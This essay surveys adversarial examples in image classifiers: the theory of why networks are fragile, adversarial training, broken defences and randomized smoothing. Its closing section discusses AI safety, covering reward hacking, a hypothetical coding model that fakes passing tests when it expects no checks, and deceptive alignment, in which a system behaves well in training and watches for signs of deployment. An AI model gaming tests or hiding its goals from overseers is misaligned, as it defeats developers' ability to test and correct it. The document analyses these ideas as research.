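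Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found sets that grow much more slowly. They searched only half-spaces (all images on one side of a flat boundary) and measured the results on images they had not used in the search.

| Inputs | Largest change per value | Set | Set after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 784 coordinates | 1 standard deviation | 5.2% | 26.4% |
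| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 grey levels | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 grey levels | 5.2% | 7.3% |

The search works well on the Gaussian noise, where theory gives a minimum of 26 percent for a set of 5 percent. For CIFAR-10, the geometry of the images makes a robust error of at most about 6.3 percent unavoidable for a classifier with 5 percent standard error, but ordinary networks have a robust error near 100 percent. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not the main cause of the failure on these datasets.

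The half-space shows where errors could lie if a classifier were right everywhere else. It is not itself a classifier, and finding one with those errors may be hard or impossible. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the true limit also depends on the labels, which the search ignores. These are good reasons to expect the best achievable robust error to be above 6.3 percent, but they are not geometric reasons that apply to every error set.

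Gilmer and colleagues had reached a similar result for MNIST. A half-space containing 1 percent of the digits lay at an average $\ell_2$ distance of 6.59 from the digits, but an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors at an average distance of 1.3. MNIST digits vary mostly along about 100 directions, whereas points on a sphere vary equally in all directions, so errors on MNIST can lie far from the digits.

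Adversarial training provides a simpler argument against using the sphere as a model of photographs. Networks could become more robust on the sphere only by making fewer errors, but adversarial training made the networks of Tsipras and colleagues more robust on CIFAR-10 even though they made more errors.

A dataset can avoid the limits set by the geometric theorems only if its images occupy very little of the space. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a robust classifier exists, nearly all the inputs of at least one class lie in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. To see why, suppose a classifier gives one label to a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions. Only the inputs more than 0.01 from the surface are safe from a change of length 0.01, and they fill $0.99^{3072}$ of the ball, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion.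 Small volume alone is not enough, because two classes could share the same small region. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if the regions of different classes are also far enough apart.

### Networks with random weights

A network gives unstable answers even before training. The simplest case is a linear rule $w\cdot x$ whose $n$ weights are independent normal numbers with variance $1/n$, a standard way to start training. Its output on an input $x$ typically has size about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt n$. The weight vector has length close to 1, so moving $x$ a distance $t$ in its direction changes the output by about $t$. A move of about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt n$ is therefore enough to change the output's sign. For an image with 3,072 values, this is 1.8 percent of $\|x\|_2$, or about 2 grey levels per value at medium brightness.

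Deep networks behave the same way. Daniely and Shacham proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that a change of this order, up to logarithmic factors, reverses the answer of a random network whose layers become narrower. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the result to many other shapes of network in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021). Their explanation is that such networks compute functions very close to linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed for trained networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers convolutional networks, the kind engineers most often use for images, but requires larger changes and gives no method of finding them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial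 Perturbations*, reduced the size of the change to order $\|x\|_2/\sqrt n$ and proved that a single gradient step finds it with probability at least 95 percent.

The core of their proof fits in a few lines. With high probability, the output at $x$ is no larger than some constant $a$, the gradient there has length at least $C$, and within a distance $2a/C$ of $x$ the gradient changes by at most $C/3$. The gradient therefore keeps a length of at least $2C/3$ throughout that region. An attacker who follows it for a distance $2a/C$ changes the output by at least

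$$\frac{2a}{C}\times\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3},$$

which is more than $a$, so the sign flips. The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers whose width does not grow too much from one to the next, and with smooth units, which excludes the common ReLU unit that sets negative values to zero.

An untrained network only guesses, so these theorems show that its answers change easily, not that correct answers go wrong. They are relevant to real classifiers only if the initial instability survives training. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that the instability can survive when the data do not vary in every direction. For example, some pixels in the corners of MNIST images are black, with value 0, in every training image. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to its pixel's value, so the weights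 for those pixels keep their random starting values. An adversary can exploit those weights by brightening the pixels.

This suggests two remedies. Starting with weights of variance $1/n^2$ instead of $1/n$ makes the change needed in the unused directions about as long as the input itself. A penalty on large weights also works, because it shrinks the unused weights a little at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005, 40,000 steps reduce them to 14 percent of their starting size.

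Shafahi and colleagues' enlarged digits are data of this kind, since the pixels in each block are always equal. Enlargement doesn't make the best possible classifier more fragile, but ordinary training produced networks that were much easier to fool on the larger images. Adversarial training removed this difference, and the size of the change needed to fool the network then doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem for the best classifier predicts. Unused directions may explain part of the extra fragility after ordinary training, although the experiment did not isolate their effect. Photographs vary at least slightly in most directions, so the theorem about unused directions applies to them only approximately.

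### Too few parameters?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network needs many more parameters to fit its training data smoothly than to fit them at all. Let there be $m$ training examples with $n$ coordinates, scaled so that inputs have length about 1, and let the labels contain some noise. If a function with $p$ parameters fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant, or steepest slope, is at least of order

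$$\sqrt{\frac{mn}{p}} .$$

The proof resembles the counting argument for finite classes. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$, and give every input a random label, $+1$ or $-1$. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, which means that on a random input such a function is nearly always close to its average value. It then cannot equal $+1$ on a large share of inputs and $-1$ on another large share. At least one of these shares is smaller than about $e^{-n/L^2}$, so the chance that the function fits all $m$ labels is at most about $e^{-mn/L^2}$. With $N$ functions to choose from, the chance that any of them fits is at most

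$$N e^{-mn/L^2}.$$

A smooth family with $p$ parameters behaves like a finite class with $\ln N$ of order $p$, up to logarithmic factors, so the chance is negligible unless $L^2$ is at least about $mn/p$.

For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each and a network with 10 million parameters, $mn/p$ is 15.4 and its square root is 3.9. Lowering the bound to 1 would take 154 million parameters. That number is also roughly sufficient, because one can place a smooth bump on each training image, and storing the images and labels takes $50{,}000\times 3{,}073$ numbers.

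A slope of 3.9 is not very steep. If the constants in the theorem were 1, an image would have to change by at least about a quarter of its length before an output of $+1$ could fall to 0. A change of 8 grey levels is about 6 percent of the length of an image of medium brightness. The law therefore allows a network of this size to be far more robust than ordinary ones. It also concerns the steepest point of the function, which may be far from most inputs. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data with an extremely small average squared slope, so the law does not imply that most images have adversarial examples nearby.

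Bubeck and Sellke's case for applying the law to real images rests on a comparison they call highly speculative. In earlier adversarial training experiments on MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from 10 to 90 percent at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95 percent at about 3 million. The law predicts between 1 and 10 million if MNIST has an effective dimension of 15 to 150 instead of 784. For ImageNet, a similar guess gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the largest robustly trained networks at the time had between 100 million and a billion. The predictions depend heavily on the effective dimension, which nobody knows how to measure reliably for this purpose.

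They depend on isoperimetry even more. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves that for arbitrary distributions the bound falls to order $\sqrt{m/p}$, which is 0.07 in the example, too low to impose a practical limit. In that case about one parameter per training example might be enough. Other extensions have been more favourable to the law. *Does Order Matter* (2026), for example, describes a version that covers the losses engineers commonly use to train classifiers.

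Engineers can also avoid the law by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite Rice and colleagues, who improved robustness by stopping early. Training a small network to imitate a large one does not avoid the law, because the bound depends mainly on the size of the final network. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that a vote of many classifiers might supply the extra capacity in place of a single large network, but they have not proved that the two are equivalent.

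### What gradient descent prefers

A network with enough parameters to be robust will be robust only if training finds suitable weights. Many settings of the weights fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends to reach some of them rather than others, although the loss contains no term that favors them. Theorists call this tendency implicit bias. In 2022 Vardi and colleagues proved that it can lead to a fragile two-layer network even when a robust one exists for the same data. In 2023 Frei and colleagues proved the same for clustered data on which the trained network also classifies new examples accurately.

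A calculation with 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions shows why keeping weights small can make a network fragile. The cluster centres are vectors of length 100 at right angles to each other, half labelled $+1$ and half $-1$. One network has a separate unit for each cluster, which responds only when the input is more than halfway towards that centre. A second network has just two units, one that adds up the evidence for all 50 positive centres and one that does the same for the 50 negative centres. Both networks output exactly $+1$ or $-1$ at each centre.

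| Network | Sum of squared weights, without thresholds | Shortest change that flips the answer at a centre |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per cluster | 4 | 71 |
| Two shared units | 0.28 | 10 |

The shared units need much smaller weights because each covers 50 clusters. With the common losses, gradient descent tends towards networks with small weights relative to their margin, which favours the shared units here. But these units add up small amounts of evidence from 50 clusters, so an adversary can exploit them by moving the input slightly towards all the negative centres and away from all the positive ones. The same change of length 10 works at every positive centre.

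Gilmer and colleagues found that training can move a network away from a robust solution. They started the network with squaring units at a setting that classified both spheres without errors, then trained it in the usual way. The average loss on test data fell further, but the worst loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find adversarial examples. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the average loss, and training increased that confidence by changing coefficients that had been correct.

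For photographs, the best evidence that training matters comes from adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues used it to reach a robust accuracy of 42 percent, while ordinary training with the same network design and images gave almost none. Weights that resist many of the attacks therefore exist for that design, but ordinary training did not find them. This does not confirm the particular mechanism in the theorems, which concern two-layer networks and groups of inputs nearly at right angles to each other, whereas photographs of cats and dogs have much more in common.

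### Explanations that can hold together

The limits set by geometry and size apply to every network with the given data and number of parameters, so they must allow at least the 42 percent that adversarial training achieved. They cannot explain why ordinary networks fail on nearly every image, but they might explain part of the robust error that remains after adversarial training.

The explanations based on random weights and implicit bias are compatible. Training starts from an unstable function, leaves it unchanged in directions where the data do not vary, and may produce fragile rules in the other directions by relying on useful but fragile features. The explanation based on network size is compatible with both, since a network may be too small to contain a robust solution, and training may fail to find one even in a network that is large enough. Bubeck and Sellke cite several experiments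 in which larger networks improved robustness more than they usually improve ordinary accuracy.

The geometric explanation and the law of robustness are harder to apply fully to photographs, because both assume that data are spread out in many directions. The slow growth of half-spaces on CIFAR-10 is evidence that the dataset as a whole is not. This measurement does not refute Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, which also covers mixtures of spread-out components that may lie far apart. But if the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were 100, the theorem's bound for 10 million parameters would drop from 3.9 to 0.7.

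Human vision counts most strongly against limits that apply to every classifier. If small changes could reverse any classifier's answer on most photographs, they would reverse people's answers too. Fawzi and colleagues conclude from their own theorem that, if people are robust, a smooth generator with very many random inputs cannot correctly describe natural images. Pal and colleagues make the same argument about the volume that natural images occupy. Human vision is much weaker evidence about the role of random weights, network size or gradient descent, because brains do not learn to see the way engineers train networks.

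The argument assumes that people are robust, as Fawzi and colleagues do. Most attacks follow the gradient of a network, and nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system. The altered photographs that people name correctly were usually designed to fool a network rather than a person. Networks also often looked robust until researchers attacked them with a better search.

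## Did theory help to make classifiers robust?

Most defences against adversarial examples worked only until someone attacked them with a better search. The two that have held up are adversarial training and randomized smoothing. Adversarial training grew out of a mathematical formulation of the problem, but no theorem guarantees that it makes a deep network robust. Randomized smoothing has a theorem that guarantees robustness to small changes in the input.

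### Adversarial training with projected gradient descent

The 2014 version of adversarial training altered each image with a single gradient step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied it to ImageNet and got networks that resisted single-step attacks. Some of these networks classified altered images better than unaltered ones. The attack uses the correct label to compute its step, so the change can reveal the label, and the networks had learned to use this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that networks trained on large single-step changes were not robust to an attack with many steps.

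They trained against the stronger attack instead. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random member $x_0$ of the perturbation set $P(x)$ and repeats

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x}\,\ell(h_\theta(x_t),y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any point outside $P(x)$ to the nearest point inside it. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 grey levels, one round of training went as follows:

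1. Change every value in a batch of images by a random amount of up to 8 levels.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than 8 levels from the original, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken seven steps.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images.

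Each round needs eight gradient calculations, whereas ordinary training needs one.

The formulation comes from robust optimization. Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who by 1945 was studying decision rules that minimize the largest possible loss. It sets a clear goal, because no allowed attack can succeed if the loss is small on every member of the perturbation set. It also treats attack and defence as parts of one problem, so a better attack gives a better way to train.

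Theory gave weaker support for the algorithm. Changing the weights in step 5 also changes which altered image is worst, so lowering the loss on the old one might not help. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, rules this out if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Near a maximum, slightly changing the altered image barely changes the loss, so only the direct effect of the weights matters. Neither condition holds for these networks, because their units have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues used the method anyway and found that the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

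They also had no proof that PGD would find the most damaging changes, since the loss can have many separate peaks. To examine this, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients.

| Attack on the trained network | MNIST accuracy, changes up to 0.3 | CIFAR-10 accuracy, changes up to 8 grey levels |
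|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Single step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The success of adversarial training depended heavily on network size. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although the same networks classified images accurately after ordinary training.

### Defences that hid the gradient

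Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack their networks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked one of these networks and eight other defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and their reported results held up.

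One of the failed defences, thermometer encoding, came directly from an explanation of adversarial examples. Its designers accepted Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's argument that networks are fragile because they are nearly linear, and tried to break the linearity. They replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves this row the same, so the gradient is zero and the usual attack, which relies on the gradient, doesn't work. The designers built an attack for the encoded images and reported 50 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 80 percent with adversarial training.

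Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding to compute the network's answer, but replaced each digit with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. Their attack cut robust accuracy from 50 percent to 0 for the encoding alone, and from 80 percent to 30 for the encoding combined with adversarial training. The combined defence did worse than adversarial training alone because the network had trained against the designers' weaker attack.

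| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Compressing the image or rebuilding it from patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | ImageNet | 33% | 0% |
| Replacing the image with a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

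(For random resizing, the 33 percent covers only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack.)

The defence that was only partly defeated replaced each MNIST digit with the nearest one that a generator could produce. The theorem by Fawzi and colleagues about this step helps only if the classifier already resists changes from one generated image to another, and this classifier did not. Athalye and colleagues found that the generator could produce digits that looked almost the same as real ones but fooled the classifier. If the defence had always found the nearest generated digit, its accuracy under attack would have been zero. It kept 55 percent because its imperfect search also made the attack harder.

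These designers had tested their defences, but their searches for adversarial examples failed for reasons unrelated to robustness. One team switched off units of the network at random and tested this defence with a single gradient step. The step used the gradient for one random choice of units, which often differed from the gradient for other choices. Averaging the gradient over ten random choices before each of many steps reduced accuracy to zero. The designers of random resizing had dismissed a similar attack as "computationally impossible".

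Some published results already showed signs that the attacks used to test defenses were too weak. An attacker with full access to a network can do anything an outsider can, so a direct attack should never do worse than images made for another network. Against thermometer encoding with adversarial training, images made for another network lowered accuracy to 67 percent, while the designers' direct attack lowered it only to 80 percent. The true robust accuracy was therefore at most 67 percent.

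Goodfellow describes the underlying mistake as one about who moves first. Researchers who tested a new defence only with existing attacks were studying the easier case, where the attacker commits to a method first and the defender can usually win by training on its output. Winning is extremely difficult for a defender who commits first, because the attacker can then adapt. Statistical guarantees about test sets do not help, because a large test set gives a precise estimate of how often one attack succeeds, while robust error depends on the best possible attack.

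### Thirteen more defences

The share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for a particular defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had passed adaptive tests. They defeated all thirteen using known techniques and found that most added no robustness. They had chosen the defences to cover a variety of ideas, so the result is not an estimate of the failure rate among all defences, but they reported on every one they had chosen.

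One of the thirteen defences rejects an image as suspicious if random noise easily changes the network's answer, or if an attack needs too many steps to change it. To test it, the designers combined four aims in one loss, which was hard to optimise. Their PGD code also left out the sign operation, so its steps became tiny whenever the network was confident. Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler method, making an altered image that the network misclassified with high confidence and then moving it in a straight line back towards the original until it passed both checks. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, and the defence flagged none of the altered images.

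Many designers had tested their defences by reusing an adaptive attack that broke an earlier one, without working out how to change it to suit their own. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic test can replace adapting the attack to each defence, because for any given attack someone can build a fragile defence that stops it. AutoAttack, a standard set of automatic attacks, only partly defeated two of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

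Before these two surveys, Carlini and Wagner had evaded ten proposed methods of detecting adversarial examples, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

### Randomized smoothing

A proof would end this cycle, but existing methods of proof did not work for large networks. In 2019, exact methods could handle networks of at most about 100,000 units. Bounds on how far each layer can stretch its input were usually far too loose, like the 792,792 for AlexNet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoided the problem by proving the robustness of a vote rather than of the network itself.

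Let $f$ be any classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds random noise to the image many times, asks $f$ to label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label:

$$g(x)=\text{the label } c \text{ that maximizes } \Pr[f(x+\sigma z)=c].$$

Here $z$ is standard normal noise in every coordinate and $\sigma$ sets its strength. Suppose the winning label has probability at least $p_A$ and every other label at most $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every change of $\ell_2$ length less than

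$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$.

For example, suppose there are two labels and $f$ labels 90 percent of the noisy copies "cat". Moving the image by a distance $d$ moves all the noisy copies by $d$. The classifier that would lose "cat" votes fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, by an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Its boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the original image, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$, so "cat" keeps its majority until $d$ reaches $1.28\,\sigma$. No other classifier with 90 percent "cat" votes can do worse, so the guarantee holds however $f$ works. With $\sigma=0.5$, the certified radius is 0.64.

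Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so engineers estimate them from a sample. If 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies are classified as cats, the true share is at least 89.7 percent with 99.9 percent confidence, and the radius is 0.63. If the sample has only 100 copies and 90 are classified as cats, the lower limit on the share is about 77.5 percent and the radius falls to 0.38. Even if all 100,000 copies are classified as cats, the certified radius is only about $3.8\,\sigma$.

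Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula can't be improved using the vote shares alone, because for any change longer than $R$, some classifier with the same shares switches its prediction. Their ImageNet results follow.

| Certified $\ell_2$ radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Correct and certified | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
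| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

Better attacks cannot lower the certified figures, though each certificate has a chance of at most 0.1 percent of being wrong because of an unlucky sample. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.

The certified radii are small, however. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of an ImageNet photograph, alters each value by a third of a grey level. The changes that fooled AlexNet in 2013 would have a length of about 2.5 in an image of this size, and an adversary who may change every value by 4 grey levels can reach a length of 6.1. The added noise has a length of about 97 when $\sigma$ is 0.25, almost 200 times the certified radius of 0.5, so the base network has to learn to classify very noisy images and loses accuracy on clean ones. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds,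 while a prediction from 100 noisy copies without a certificate took 0.15 seconds.

Smoothing also cannot fix a rule that uses the wrong features. Cohen and colleagues proved that it leaves a two-label linear rule unchanged. Smoothing would correctly certify the rule that sums 10,000 weak coordinates for a typical $\ell_2$ radius of 5, but moving every coordinate by 0.1 is a change of length 10, which still defeats the rule.

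Engineers had tried the voting procedure before anyone proved a guarantee for it. According to *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cao and Gong proposed it in 2017 as a practical defence, using uniform noise. Lécuyer and colleagues then proved the first guarantee with inequalities from differential privacy, the mathematics of protecting personal data, and used it to train the first certified ImageNet classifier. The theorems turned an untested defence into one whose guarantees hold however skilled the attacker is. They also gave engineers the new aim of making a network accurate under random noise, which ordinary training can do well.

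### Robust accuracy in 2026

Researchers now compare robust networks mainly on RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack as its standard test, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) explains. RobustBench's accuracy figures are still upper limits, for the reasons Tramèr and colleagues gave, but they are more reliable than figures from before 2018.

The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 correctly classifies 93.7 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 73.7 percent of images attacked with changes of up to 8 grey levels. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first on RobustBench, although Bunzel's comparison includes a network with 75.3 percent robust accuracy. The best robust accuracy has risen by nearly 30 points since 2017.

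On ImageNet, the strongest network in Bunzel's comparison is 78.8 percent accurate on unaltered photographs and 62.1 percent accurate under attacks that change pixels by up to 4 grey levels. The largest transformer in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reached 47.6 percent under such attacks. Nearly all the robust ImageNet networks that Bunzel examined used no extra training data, so the progress on ImageNet came mainly from better network designs and training methods.

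The best networks remain about 15 points behind the people in a small trial by Bartoldson and colleagues. The group forecast that matching people would take $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Scale has produced large gains, but with the methods of 2024 it would not close the gap at any realistic cost.

Certified accuracy is lower even for smaller changes. Carmon and colleagues certified 63.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes up to a quarter of the usual limit. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* states that the radii certified by smoothing are still typically smaller than changes people cannot see. It also describes adversarial training as hard to scale to large models and weak against kinds of change not included in the training. Language models also remain vulnerable to inputs crafted to make them misbehave.

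### Votes of many networks

The learners proved optimal in 2026 also rely on votes. Smoothing combines one network's predictions on many noisy copies of an image, while these learners use bagging, which combines predictions on a single image from many networks, each trained on a different sample of the data. Hanneke and Shaeiri proposed testing a vote of adversarially trained deep networks, but by early December 2026 nobody seems to have tried it.

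Earlier results on combining networks are discouraging but not conclusive. Two of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated combined several networks, and Athalye and colleagues note that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member. Neither result covers combinations in which each network resists all allowed changes to its own training examples. The theorems on bagging require such networks, and adversarial training nearly produces them on CIFAR-10.

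The need for more computation and data may be the larger obstacle. Ten networks need about ten times the computation of one, even if they train in parallel. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's method, each network also trains on only about half the examples, or 25,000 images for CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy drops when training images are scarce. A fair test would compare the vote with a single larger network given the same total computation.

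### Where the practical gains came from

The certified radius of smoothing is the only practical gain that is itself a theorem. Two other gains came from theoretical work but depend on it less. The Gaussian model led researchers to train on unlabelled images, and an upper bound on robust error led to TRADES, although early stopping later made plain adversarial training about as robust as TRADES.

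Engineers could write down the right objective for adversarial training in 2017 because statisticians had studied robust optimization problems of that form for decades. They worked out the details by experiment, and learned only by trying it that projected gradient descent (PGD) solves the problem well enough on deep networks.

Some theoretical explanations came after the experimental results they explain. Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks need to be large, and four years later Bubeck and Sellke's law gave a possible reason. Experiments also showed the robust generalization gap before Schmidt and colleagues proved theorems on data, and Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro on proper learners, that might explain it.

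Other improvements, including early stopping, were made without a supporting theorem. Hanneke and Shaeiri mention experiments in which smooth units worked better than the usual ones with a kink, and say these findings need new theory. Generated images are the most important case. In the comparison by Huang, Chen and Lin, generated images and a larger network together produced an improvement equal to about half of the total gain on CIFAR-10 since 2017, and this improvement has not yet been fully explained.

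## Can theory catch safety failures before they are observed?

Researchers discovered adversarial examples by experiment, and most of the later gains in robustness also came from experiment. Some people draw a general lesson from this: if a mature theory can leave out so basic a failure, nobody should rely on theory to find the failures of advanced AI in advance. The reasoning has four steps:

1. By 2013 statistical learning theory was mature, with about four decades of theorems behind it.
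2. Adversarial examples were a basic failure of the systems that the theory was about.
3. An experiment revealed the failure, and no theorem had done so.
4. Theories of advanced AI are much less developed, so they will do no better, and researchers should look for failures by testing real systems.

Learning theory was mature for linear rules and other simple classes, but it barely applied to the deep networks in which Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples. Theorists could have used it to find the weakness in linear rules, but not the one in deep networks.

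An experiment revealed the failure after years of testing had not. Engineers measured accuracy on held-out images from the same source as the training images, so their tests used the same definition of error as the theorems. The case is therefore evidence against trusting standard tests as well as theorems.

Whether theories of advanced AI will do any better depends on why learning theorists missed this failure.

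### What counts as an error

A theorem about errors covers only what its definition of error includes. The bounds available in 2013 covered standard error, and theorists proved theorems about robust error only after they had changed the definition.

A guarantee about advanced AI would have the same limitation, and the right definition is harder to choose. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates two problems that people often confuse in models trained by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more frequent. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting accordingly. Either can occur without the other. A program that steered a boat in circles to collect points was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a reward. A coding model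 would be seeking reward without hacking it if it noticed that it could fake a passing test, concluded that a grader would probably catch this, and solved the task properly.

Suppose someone proved that a coding model hacks its reward in fewer than one task in a million. The model could satisfy the theorem for as long as it predicted that graders would catch any hacking. The theorem would not limit what the model did once it predicted that nobody was checking, just as low error on unperturbed inputs does not limit error on adversarially perturbed ones.

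Some failures have lacked a definition precise enough to use in a theorem. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered trained networks that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. They wanted methods to verify whether a network was doing this. The verification methods of the time, many of them developed in response to adversarial examples, checked relations between a network's inputs and outputs. They were difficult to apply to this problem because nobody had formally specified what it means for a network to optimize something.

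Robust error is different, because Dekel and Shamir had already defined it for deleted features, but nobody applied the idea to small changes in the pixels of a neural network's input. If that was the main problem, the remedy is to keep doing theory and to try existing definitions on current systems, which takes little effort. But a definition for a slightly different threat can also mislead. Preparing for deletions favoured classifiers that an adversary could easily fool by changing every pixel a little.

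### What testing can reach

For image classifiers, the case for testing is strong, because searches exposed both the original failure and one failed defence after another. But the failure was also easy to test for, because the networks already existed, researchers had full access to them, and a wrong answer in a laboratory did no harm. Tests of today's AI models may reveal little about future ones. Apollo Research, which studies AI models for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend), now makes tests of current models its second priority. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives the reason that these tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". The organisation's first priority is now to study how trends in training, such as reinforcement learning on longer tasks, shape behaviour.

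Some failures might also never appear in tests. Hubinger and colleagues described one such possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a trained system has a goal that differs from its training objective and has learned that its developers will modify it if it acts on that goal. It therefore behaves as they want during training and looks for signs that training is over. These could include running for longer than usual, having more memories than before, or seeing the answer to a calculation that was infeasible during training, such as the factors of a certain 617-digit number used to test encryption.

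Developers could try to make training and use look identical. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this is feasible, because people want AI systems to solve new problems, which would differ from those in training. They call their analysis speculative. But if such a system existed, good test results would not show that it was safe, and researchers would have to learn this from argument rather than from the tests.

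Researchers repeatedly mistook a failed attack for evidence that a network was robust, even though classifiers don't change their behaviour when they are being tested. Testing will be less reliable for systems that can detect a test and behave differently during it.

### Deconfusion

Learning theorists correctly answered the question they had set themselves. On this view of the case, it was the wrong question, and the lesson is to put more work into finding the right ones.

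Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued for such work in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, though he was not writing about adversarial examples. He calls the aim "deconfusion", by which he means becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As an example, he recalls wondering at age ten how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides of the equation. Soares says the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Later mathematicians developed clearer concepts, which students can now learn.

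Soares thinks that "optimization" and aiming a powerful AI system at a chosen task are still confused concepts. MIRI's agent foundations researchers look for precise versions of such concepts, especially for reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. One result is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Few engineers have any use for it, but Soares values it because a few years earlier nobody could write down a theory of how to do this, even in principle.

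Part of the history of adversarial examples supports Soares's claim that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". Once researchers had a precise definition of robust error, they could train networks to reduce it and prove theorems about it. Soares also compares one possible outcome of MIRI's work to interval arithmetic, in which a computer returns a lower and an upper limit for each result instead of a single number. This guarantees how large the error can be, though it doesn't make calculations faster. The certified radius of randomized smoothing is a similar guarantee.

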